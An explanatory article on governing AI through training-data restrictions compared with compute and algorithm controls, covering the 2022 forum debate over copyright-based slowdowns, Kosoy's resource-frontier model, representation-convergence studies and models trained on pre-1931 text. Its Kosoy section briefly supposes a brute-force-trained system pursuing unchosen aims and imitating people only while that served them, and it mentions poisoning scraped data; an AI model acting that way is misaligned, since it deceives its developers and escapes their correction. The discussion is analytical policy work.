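# Restrictions on training data compared with compute and algorithm controls in AI governance

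## The three inputs to AI and what it means to restrict each

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. An automated training process runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This process has three technical inputs. Compute is processing power, in practice supplied by thousands of specialised chips. Algorithms are the model designs and training methods that determine which calculations the chips perform. Data is the text, code, images or other material from which the model learns. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call these three inputs the "AI triad", an older term, and treat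 skilled people as a further input on which all three depend.

Training compute, training data and algorithmic efficiency have all grown fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year.

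A government can try to restrict any of the three inputs. A compute control limits the chips or the number of calculations available for training or running AI, as American export controls on advanced chips do. An algorithm control limits researching, publishing, exporting or using particular training methods or model designs. A data restriction sets binding limits on the data anyone may collect, share or use to train a model. Most official effort so far has gone into compute, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as the most prominent lever in existing legislation and proposed treaties. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places duties on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run.

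The argument for adding data to the list is that data helps determine which models are reachable, meaning which ones a developer could produce with the permitted data, compute and algorithms. Knowing where data enters the development process helps in assessing that argument.

### How a model is made

Most companies disclose little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of its language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. These models are small by the standards of the leading companies, but the sequence of stages is typical.

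Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict very large amounts of data, which for a language model means predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by shorter runs on selected mathematics, code and long documents. The whole process took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

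A common rule of thumb for the compute used in such a run is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the larger Olmo, that gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. The formula depends on the number of tokens but not their content, so training a given model on a trillion tokens of virology takes the same compute as training it on a trillion tokens of cookery.

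Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The Olmo team fine-tuned its model first on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simulated tasks and the scoring together make up a training environment. Scoring can be automatic in mathematics and programming, because software can check the answer. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about nine days.

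Data means something different by this point, since the model now generates much of the text it learns from. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) calculated the energy used in each Olmo 3 stage. For the larger reasoning model (a version that writes out intermediate steps before answering), generating the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, took 87% of the energy used for preference pairs and reinforcement learning combined. The team had also used a supercomputer to produce synthetic data (examples generated by a model or simulation) for the later stages. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs.

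The three inputs are not independent, because a developer with enough chips and a capable model can generate training data. A shortcut is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can spread existing capabilities cheaply. A rule that covers only text collected from the world would not restrict either method.

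### Four kinds of data restriction

People use "restricting data" for measures that have little in common. A restriction can apply to the amount of data, its content, its source or licence, or who may access it.

A limit on the amount of training data might forbid developers from training on more than ten trillion tokens. For a model of a given size, training on fewer tokens takes less compute, so the cap would work much like a compute control and be just as insensitive to subject matter. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make a related argument in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, that controlling access to data could slow the growth of models. They cite estimates that good public data will run out between 2026 and 2032.

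A limit by content restricts training data according to its subject matter. A law might require developers to remove laboratory instructions for growing dangerous viruses before pretraining begins. This is called data filtering, and making it compulsory is one of the measures that Hausenloy and colleagues favour. They concede that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as restricted material. A developer may want to remove racist text, for example, but a model may need exposure to such text to detect and counter racism.

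A limit by source or licence depends only on where the data came from and on what terms. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a national public trust that would gather material from the internet, license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and check that those developers trained on nothing else. They were concerned about private power, unemployment and the decay of freely shared knowledge online. They also recognised that model-generated data could weaken the trust's control.

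An access limit allows only approved users to use the data. One example is a background check on anyone who wants to download a dataset that a malicious user could use to build an unsafe system. A single rule can combine several kinds of limit. Requiring a licence to hold virus data, for instance, would restrict by both content and access.

### Why compute is easier to govern

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of compute let governments control it. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A cluster of 20,000 of the Nvidia chips then in use would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to everyone else. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count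 them and look up how many operations per second each performs. Finally, their supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

The same authors rate the other inputs on these properties. The ratings are their own judgements and not measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
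|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium |

Hausenloy and colleagues want more governance of data, but the properties they describe make it hard to control. Any number of developers can use the same dataset at once. Copies cost almost nothing and lose no quality, so nobody can track them all down after a leak. A dataset fits on hard drives, and encryption can disguise it. Outsiders can poison it by planting harmful material on websites that developers commonly scrape, so a developer who obeys every rule about sources may still train on something dangerous.

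Synthetic data may be the most serious problem on their list. A regulator who monitors data passing from publishers to developers would not see data that a developer generates in-house. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a model without a dangerous capability should be unable to generate the data needed to teach that capability. This is reasonable but, as they acknowledge, it covers only models inside the regulated system. One unregulated model could supply the missing data to many others.

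Hausenloy and colleagues find that data often lacks excludability, while Sastry and colleagues rate its excludability as medium. Whether the data has been published probably explains most of this difference. An owner can keep unpublished data private, but once the data is on the open web, removing the original doesn't remove the copies. A restriction is therefore much easier to enforce on a private archive of laboratory results than on text already stored on thousands of servers.

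Algorithms share most of these weaknesses. Many people can use a method at once, copy it freely, and run it without anyone outside noticing. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the United States government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. They rate algorithms below data for excludability, perhaps because a training method can fit into a short paper or one engineer's memory, while trillions of tokens cannot. Companies can keep their methods secret, but someone may still steal them.

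Compute's advantage is also shrinking in some respects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that distillation, together with techniques for spreading a training run over many sites, has made many projects less dependent on large central clusters. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues more generally that if each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, developers with modest budgets will end up close to the leaders, and a limit on total compute may not keep powerful models rare. It suggests alternatives that include regulating data and algorithms. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) accept that any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper with time, but argue that the most capable models will still come from a few large users of compute for as long as extra compute keeps producing worthwhile gains. Both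 positions can be right, since the second is about frontier models and the first is about the models that follow them. But each year of algorithmic progress makes compute controls less useful to a regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability, wherever it appears.

### What data offers that compute does not

Data restrictions are attractive because they can affect what a model learns, whereas a compute limit affects only how much it learns. Hausenloy and colleagues give this as their main reason for taking data seriously. They argue that compute governance regulates resources, while removing harmful material from training data acts on the source of a model's abilities.

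The difference is clearest with small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, which Heim and colleagues put at about a hundredth of the figure for models such as GPT-4. A compute limit low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch harmless ones, and they conclude that compute is probably the wrong thing to restrict in such cases. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which his successor revoked, set a general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Because computing power alone could not identify all the models that worried the drafters, they added a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

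Experiments are needed to show how far this advantage extends. Hausenloy and colleagues grant that some abilities and behaviours may not trace clearly to particular training examples. Where the connection is weak, removing text will achieve little even under perfect enforcement. The advantage also applies only to restrictions that select text by subject, which a cap on tokens does not do and a licensing rule does only by accident.

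### Five questions for any restriction

The same five questions apply to a limit on data, compute or algorithms, whether a legislature imposes it or a company adopts it.

1. Can anyone enforce it? An authority has to detect a breach and then be able to stop it. The four properties of compute are mostly answers to this question.

2. How precisely does it hit its target? A targeted restriction aims to remove a named capability or behaviour. An arbitrary restriction has its boundary drawn for reasons unrelated to the AI risk in question. The word is not a criticism of the rule's own purpose: a copyright rule may be fair to authors and still be arbitrary as a defence against biological weapons.

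3. How does it leak? Developers may copy the restricted input, synthesise a substitute, distil another company's model or move abroad. They may also start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone can run or alter it.

4. What does it cost, in lost benefits or in alignment? Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The example of racist text shows how a data restriction could harm it, if the restriction removes material that a model needs in order to recognise bad conduct.

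5. Can its makers undo it? Repealing a rule is easy on paper, but an overhang may have formed in the meantime, meaning unused potential that builds up behind a restriction. If developers go on accumulating chips and better methods while a rule holds back their data, lifting the rule could release several years of progress at once.

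## The 2022 dispute over using copyright law to slow AI

In December 2022, digital artists staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on ArtStation, a website where they display their work, and some were reportedly preparing to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter intellectual property law. The artists mostly wanted to protect their livelihoods, but a stricter law would also limit what AI companies could train on. This interested people who wanted to slow AI because they feared that very capable systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Many of them wrote on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, and they disagreed about whether to help the artists.

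An earlier thread, *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, had already proposed slowing AI this way by paying for artists' lawsuits against OpenAI, in the hope that a court would require developers to license their training data. On 10 December, another user asked about laws against scraping data from people who had refused consent, in *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data* (thehalliard, 2022). Thehalliard suggested that even if few people refused, the cost of keeping their data out could "at least buy time".

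On 26 December, Matthew Barnett (2022) argued against an alliance between AI safety advocates and artists in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. He used "neo-luddites" to mean people who oppose AI because it threatens workers' incomes. He was sympathetic to delaying AI for the sake of safety, and he saw little harm in telling the artists so. But he worried that safety advocates would adopt the artists' policies on the grounds that any delay was better than nothing.

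### The argument step by step

Barnett's case has five premises.

1. AI development has several inputs, mainly compute, data and algorithmic progress.
2. A rule that blocks one input leaves the others running.
3. The constraints on development shape the AI that results. A world that restricts compute will get a different AI from a world that restricts data, and some kinds of AI are easier to align than others.
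4. Limits on training data shrink the space of programs that developers can search. A limit drawn for unrelated reasons cuts into that space without regard to what would help with alignment.
5. A poor set of regulations may be hard to replace once it exists.

He concluded that arbitrary data restrictions could do more damage to alignment than the delay is worth.

Premise 2 leads to the worry about an overhang. Suppose that a copyright law held back training data for three years while developers' stock of chips grew fivefold a year, as fast as training compute for the largest models. At repeal, developers would have 125 times the compute they started with and could apply all of it to the newly permitted data. The real figure would probably be lower, since developers pay for chips by selling models, and worse models would bring in less money. Compute controls have the same problem. If the stock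 of chips stayed fixed for three years while algorithms became two to six times more efficient each year, each chip could do work that once took 8 to 216 chips. An overhang is therefore an objection to restricting any single input. Barnett expected such a jump to increase the total risk but said it was not his main objection.

Barnett's main objection concerned differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come early relative to dangerous ones. A law written to protect illustrators would do this only by coincidence. It might hold back image generators, which he thought valuable and fairly harmless, while doing little about systems that could threaten human survival.

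The argument depends mostly on premise 4. "If deep learning architectures are marble, data is the sculptor," he wrote. As an example, he imagined American copyright law rewritten so that companies could train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain. Talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago, and developers can test this guess by training on public-domain text. He was more concerned about a less visible loss, that strict copyright law might stop developers from obtaining data they think will help with alignment. They can usually obtain such data today unless it is private, and nobody can know in advance which data it will be.

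Barnett offered less support for premise 5. He gave no example of a technology law that had trapped a country in this way. The premise is also in tension with the overhang worry, since lock-in does its damage while a rule stays in place and an overhang does so when the rule ends. A single law could carry both risks, but a higher chance of one means a lower chance of the other. A commenter also pointed out that safety advocates are a small interest group who cannot choose which regulations pass. On this view, they should support any proposal that is better than doing nothing, after allowing for the chance that it blocks a better one.

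Barnett made an exception for short timelines. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, he thought there might be little to do except help vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed regulations. If it was further away, he expected other chances to regulate AI explicitly to prevent extinction, which he thought was a better and more honest strategy. Five years from his post is December 2027.

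### Weighing delay against alignment

Barnett concludes by comparing how long a law would delay dangerous AI with how long it would delay methods for aligning AI. For example, if a law delayed dangerous AI by two years and alignment by one, alignment researchers would gain a year, but they would lose a year if it delayed alignment by three. Nobody in the thread had real figures for either delay, so commenters mostly argued about which was likely to be longer.

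Stephen Casper replied to Barnett that harm to alignment research matters only relative to the harm to risky research, and asked for a concrete scenario in which a copyright law would hurt alignment research more. He also thought Barnett had underestimated the delay, because laws that made image generators harder to build would reduce the revenue of companies doing riskier work, discourage research that could later feed into more dangerous systems, and set precedents that could carry over to other kinds of AI.

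Lauro Langosco took a similar position. He argued that any strong data restriction would have the clear first-order effect of slowing AI capabilities, while its effects on alignment are more speculative and probably weaker. He accepted that a ban on fine-tuning with chatbot users' data might do harm, but doubted that the artists' proposals would go that far.

Quintin Pope came closest to giving the story that Casper wanted. He thought the best hopes for alignment began with imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy the human behavior in its training data. He argued that current language models acquire human values mainly through imitation, and that broad limits on human-produced data would make this less reliable. A model that learned from a narrow group of people might pick up their obvious opinions but miss subtler features of how people think and what they value. He added that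 such limits could be unfair, because they would deny many people any influence over the values of the first very powerful systems.

Jaime Sevilla doubted that copyright law would affect the data that matters for alignment. He expected the useful data to be scores and direct feedback on a model's answers, most of which is not public. Stricter enforcement might even help, because companies have little reason to build large curated datasets if anyone can copy them.

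Pope and Sevilla were describing different stages of training. Scores and feedback are used mostly during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the developer can commission or generate them. The broad imitation that Pope described happens during pretraining, which uses the text that a copyright law would restrict. The disagreement therefore depends on how much pretraining and later stages each shape a model's eventual conduct, which experiments can measure. Sevilla's point is enough to answer Barnett if later training can supply good conduct whatever came before, but Pope's worry is serious if later training mostly selects among characters that the model has already learned to imitate.

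Even on Pope's account, the size of the loss depends on what the law removes. A commenter, c.trout, had not heard artists demand an absolute ban on training with copyrighted work, only that developers ask permission or pay. c.trout also had not heard anyone call for a ban on scraping the enormous quantity of web text that is not artistic work. Casper likewise doubted that Congress would create the regime in Barnett's example. These objections weaken the example more than the principle. David Manheim complained that the principle was too abstract, since "restricting data" is not specific enough to judge as a policy. Barnett conceded that he had been vague and said that he would not endorse, for example, funding the artists' lobbying group.

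Two replies concerned who would bear the delay. Chris Leong worried that copyright limits would slow responsible projects in Western countries relative to less responsible ones elsewhere. Another participant quoted Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had argued that attempts to slow AI tend to penalise safety-conscious developers. In his example, public pressure leads to compute restrictions on companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, but not on companies that call their equally powerful products "tools". This objection applies at least as strongly to data limits, since a dataset is easier to hide than a data centre.

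### Pressure towards other training methods

Barnett's post left out an argument from the earlier thread *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, where a contributor pointed out that data limits could change the methods developers use. Models that learn by predicting text need enormous amounts of human writing, while reinforcement learning agents need far less because they learn from their own attempts at a task. The contributor thought text predictors were much more benign, so a law that made text scarce could push the industry towards the more dangerous method. Pope's argument suggests that the difference would matter because a system that learns from scores has no human example to imitate and may find ways of scoring well that no person would choose.

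Others in the thread replied that the most likely route to very powerful AI combined both methods. One of them still preferred that combination to systems like MuZero, which DeepMind trained to master board games and video games without human examples. Developers have since adopted the combination, as in Olmo 3, without a data law giving them a reason to. A copyright restriction today would therefore change the proportions of the mixture by making pretraining text more expensive, but it would not affect the data that a model generates in its training environments.

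Like Barnett, Roman Leventov accepted that data shapes what a model can do, but he wanted to use this to regulate AI. In *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma* (2023), he proposed dividing AI into specialised services, each covering one field such as virology or rocketry. Regulators would approve each service, and either remove dangerous knowledge from it or reserve that knowledge for users with security clearance. General language models would connect the services without holding much specialist knowledge. Their developers would have to train on approved datasets, and might demonstrate this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Leventov conceded that the scheme would still need intrusive surveillance of compute to catch anyone training outside the system.

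In December 2023 he went further, suggesting that governments pay more attention to competence in particular fields and govern it by controlling access to training data. He expected AGI to emerge from many different components, so he thought compute limits on general intelligence would fail fairly soon. A commenter agreed that compute governance might last only a couple of years but did not think data governance would last longer, because people constantly generate new data and a regulator would struggle to notice someone secretly collecting it. The commenter added that later designs that learn more like the brain might need so little data that scarcity would not hold them back. Compute limits could at least slow the search for such designs, the commenter thought, though not their use once found.

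Leventov accepted that data controls would not stop determined evaders, but he thought they could win much broader support than compute controls because they remove dangerous specialist knowledge without making a model worse at general reasoning. The commenter agreed that they had value for developers who cooperate. These controls restrict data based on its content and who is using it, whereas copyright law restricts data based on who owns it, so Leventov's case for data governance does not support the alliance that Barnett opposed.

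### Kosoy's three frontiers

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, gave the most structured reply to Barnett. She thought most restrictions on data and compute might well do more good than harm, but that this depended on how strict they were. Her model has three frontiers and concerns the resources needed to build transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

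- The direct frontier is the amount that a developer needs if it has all the key algorithms and makes no attempt at alignment.
- The aligned frontier is the amount needed to build an aligned system.
- The brute-force frontier, which Kosoy called the mesa-resource frontier, is the amount needed with methods like today's, which she believed still lack some key ingredients.

Brute force could work the way evolution did. Evolution is not intelligent, but through an enormous amount of trial and error it produced intelligent humans, who do not share its "goal" of spreading genes. Training at a large enough scale might likewise produce a system that had learned the missing ingredients on its own and pursued aims that nobody chose. Kosoy expected such a system to be misaligned whatever its designers intended. Even if they had trained it to imitate people, it might do so only while imitation served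 its own aims.

The frontiers for aligned AI and brute force both lie above the one for direct unaligned AI. Kosoy was unsure how the two compare but guessed that brute force needs more resources than alignment. The table shows what developers could build under four caps, using invented requirements of 10 units of resources for direct unaligned AI, 30 for aligned AI and 100 for brute force.

| Cap | Direct unaligned AI (10) | Aligned AI (30) | Brute-force unaligned AI (100) |
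|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | No | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A cap of 5 delays development because nobody can build any of the three. A cap of 20 gives the worst result, because a developer can build transformative AI but cannot align it within the cap. Kosoy's ideal policy corresponds to a cap of 50, which rules out brute force and leaves room for alignment. A cap of 200 is too lax to prevent anything. So a stricter cap is not always safer, and lowering the cap from 50 to 25 would make matters worse.

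If a government starts with a cap of 5 and relaxes it gradually, it passes through the range from 10 to 30, where unaligned AI is possible and aligned AI is not. Kosoy pointed this out as a danger of very strict rules. Jumping straight from 5 to 50 would skip that range but would be the kind of sudden release that people who worry about overhangs want to avoid. The figures of 10 and 30 also apply only once someone has discovered the missing algorithms. A cap of 20 prevents transformative AI altogether until that discovery, and then permits only the unaligned kind.

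The gap between 10 and 30 represents how much more an aligned system requires, and Kosoy gave reasons why it could be large or small. It could be large because safeguards may slow learning, and some proposed methods add a layer of work, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. Designers may also have to avoid efficient components that nobody understands well. The gap could be small because a solid theory of intelligence should improve both capability and alignment, and a system able to transform society should be able to work out what people value if it is motivated to. If the gap is close to zero, the dangerous range almost disappears.

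So far the example treats data and compute as one quantity. Kosoy noted that the aligned and brute-force frontiers might cross when there is more than one resource. Suppose the requirements are as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Route | Compute needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct unaligned AI | 10 | 10 |
| Aligned AI | 30 | 80 |
| Brute-force unaligned AI | 100 | 50 |

A compute cap of 50 permits aligned AI and blocks brute force. A data cap of 60 blocks aligned AI, which needs 80, but permits brute force, which needs 50. Both caps permit the direct route. This example assumes that Pope is right and alignment requires a great deal of human data.

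These numbers could easily be reversed. If alignment depends on running many AI systems to check one another, aligned AI might need 150 units of compute and only 30 of data. A compute cap of 120 would then block aligned AI and allow brute force, while a data cap of 40 would block brute force and allow aligned AI. Real frontiers would also be curves, because developers can replace some data with compute by generating synthetic examples. Even so, a cap does the most harm when it limits the input that alignment needs most. No one has measured which input that is, and Kosoy herself concluded that the matter was uncertain.

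### Does data decide which models are reachable?

Kosoy's model covers only the quantity of data, but Barnett's fourth premise is mainly about content. A weak form of the premise is almost true by definition. A developer who may use a body of data can also leave parts of it out, so banning some of the data cannot make any new model reachable and will usually rule out a few. The same is true of limits on compute and algorithms. For policy, the important questions are how many models a data limit rules out and whether developers could reach similar ones with the remaining data.

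James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, made a much stronger claim in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He argued that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that design choices affect only how efficiently compute turns the data into a model. After a year of training image and text generators, he reported that almost every model given the same dataset, enough parameters and enough training converged on the same behaviour. Image generators with quite different designs, for example, produced the same pictures. On this view, names like ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets. The essay is an experienced practitioner's testimony and contains no measurements.

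If Betker is right, data restrictions are more powerful than compute or algorithm controls. Limiting compute would make a model approximate its data less closely, while restricting the content of the data would change what the model learns to approximate. Leventov could then shape a model's competence by choosing its datasets, and Barnett would be right to fear a law that restricted them arbitrarily.

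*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, argues that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge, even when they learn from different data. A representation is the list of numbers into which a network converts an input, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Datasets are like different shadows cast by the same world, and models trained on different shadows all come closer to a statistical description of that world.

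Huh and colleagues measured convergence by giving two models the same thousand items and finding, for each item, the ten others that each model treated as most similar. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, so identical lists score 1. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. The researchers then used Wikipedia pictures and their captions to compare models trained only on images with models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

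They argue that each example and task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer remain as training expands. Larger models are better able to find one of the remaining representations, and networks also tend to favour simple ones.

If the hypothesis is right, removing part of the data matters less than Barnett feared, provided that what remains is large and varied. A model trained without copyrighted novels could learn much the same picture of the world from other text. Filtering out dangerous material would also be less useful, since a model might partly reconstruct a dangerous subject from related ones. However, Huh and colleagues note that models cannot converge if they have access to fundamentally different information, so a model would still lack a laboratory technique that neither appears in the remaining data nor follows from it. Huh and colleagues also expect the hypothesis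 to hold less for specialised systems, such as protein models, than for systems that perform many tasks.

The evidence for convergence is real but modest. Agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a major difference. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental resemblance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about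 which items are neighbours remained. On a test with ten neighbours among a thousand items, unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, so a score of 0.16 would show real agreement even though most neighbours would differ.

Other recent work is inconclusive. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models with a similar design resembled one another more than any of them resembled a fourth with a different design. By this measure, design predicted similarity better than the source of the data did, but a second measure did not separate the groups. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is some evidence against Betker's claim that design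 makes no difference.

Betker and Huh can both be largely right, because they made different comparisons. Betker varied the models' design but kept the data the same, while Huh and colleagues examined how models represent the world when their data differed too. Betker also emphasised that models learn the habits in a dataset that vary between groups of people, down to which photographs people tend to take. Two models could represent the same animals as similar to dogs and still differ in how they speak, what they approve of and how they respond to a request for help with a crime. A source restriction might therefore have little effect on a model's general understanding but a considerable effect on its manner and values, which were Pope's concern.

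In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) agree that data shapes a model's internal structure, and point out that most alignment methods work by altering the data. But they argue that data alone does not determine the result. Two networks can perform equally well on the same training set while computing their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in situations the training did not cover. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions also partly determine the data it learns from, which makes the outcome even harder to predict from a list of permitted data.

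They illustrate the problem with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. Suppose that two solutions compete. One is simple but misaligned, and the other is complex and does what its designers intended. The simple solution fits the data slightly worse, by an amount a for each example. The intended solution is more complex, by an amount b on a standard measure. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is roughly

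b × ln(n) − a × n

The second term, the penalty for fitting badly, grows much faster than the first and eventually exceeds it. Until then, the simple solution scores better, which is the case while n / ln(n) is less than b / a. With invented values of 0.01 for a and 10 for b, the simple solution scores better up to about 9,100 examples. A limit on the amount of data could therefore leave a developer with a simplified version of what it wanted, even if every permitted example was good.

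The formula applies to an idealised form of learning, and ordinary training follows it only loosely. The simpler solution is also not always worse. In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small networks similar to language models first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training examples. Still, only a few of a frontier model's trillions of training tokens may bear on a rare moral distinction, so the effective number of examples for that distinction could be small.

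If Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are right, data restrictions have large effects that are hard to predict from a list of what was removed. A regulator could remove a subject from the data and find that related behaviour also changed, or that the behaviour it wanted to remove survived in another form. This strengthens Barnett's warning against cutting data arbitrarily, but the same uncertainty applies to the unrestricted datasets that developers already use.

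## Models trained only on public-domain or licensed data

Barnett guessed that talking to a model built under very strict copyright rules might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. Researchers have since trained language models entirely on text that old. Others have used recent text that anyone may reuse with the owners' permission, or ordinary web pages, excluding those from sites that object to AI training. Only the models trained on old text fit Barnett's guess. The others reflect modern knowledge and mostly score close to unrestricted models with similar training budgets, though well below the best models.

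### Models trained on old text

The closest match to Barnett's example is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, which are now old enough to be in the public domain in the United States. To measure the effect of the text's age, they also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and compute on recent web pages. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

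Scanning errors probably explain part of the rest. All of talkie's text came from paper, and the software that converted the page images into text made many mistakes. In controlled tests, models trained on this kind of output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%.

After seeing a few examples, Talkie can write a little Python, a programming language created about sixty years after the newest books in its training data. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs from models trained on old text were either one line long or small changes to the examples, and modern models did far better.

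In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with talkie and with modern models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would give a score of about 25% on either test. They also rewrote part of HellaSwag in old-fashioned prose, with settings from before 1800.

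| Model | Latest training text | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy (%) | HellaSwag (%) | HellaSwag in old prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

On common-sense questions written in old prose, talkie nearly matches Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a modern model, so much of its apparent weakness in common sense comes from unfamiliarity with modern style. But it still falls far behind in science, despite having three times as many parameters. It also recalls the past less well than one might expect. It gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events it was asked about from before its training cutoff, and TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% at best.

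Keeping later text out was difficult. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a later volume of a series, because the library catalogue had dated the whole series by its first year. Such leaks were rare, since neither model recognised more than 1% of the later events that Luo and colleagues tested. But a regulator enforcing any rule about the date or source of text would depend on the same unreliable labels.

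Fine-tuning also introduced modern influence, because old books contain few examples of an assistant answering requests. Levine and colleagues built exercises from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used Anthropic's Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie answered in the numbered-list style of modern web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting only answers made up of words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words. A copyright law would also have to cover the use of modern models in fine-tuning, since distillation from them could otherwise restore much of what the law excluded.

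Both teams warn that their models may produce offensive material reflecting the period, although neither systematically measured the models' moral views. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text came from books in Harvard's library collections, so it learned mostly from people who wrote books, the kind of narrow group that worried Pope. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events, so instructions are a poor substitute for different training data here.

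Other old-text models are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models based on 3.1 billion words from before 1918, and lists Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and 80 billion training tokens. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and expect that to be enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT.

OpenAI anticipated this kind of project in evidence to the British House of Lords, which the software developer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. The company said that training on century-old books and drawings "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet the needs of today's citizens. This describes talkie fairly, but a developer limited to public-domain or licensed data can use far more than century-old books.

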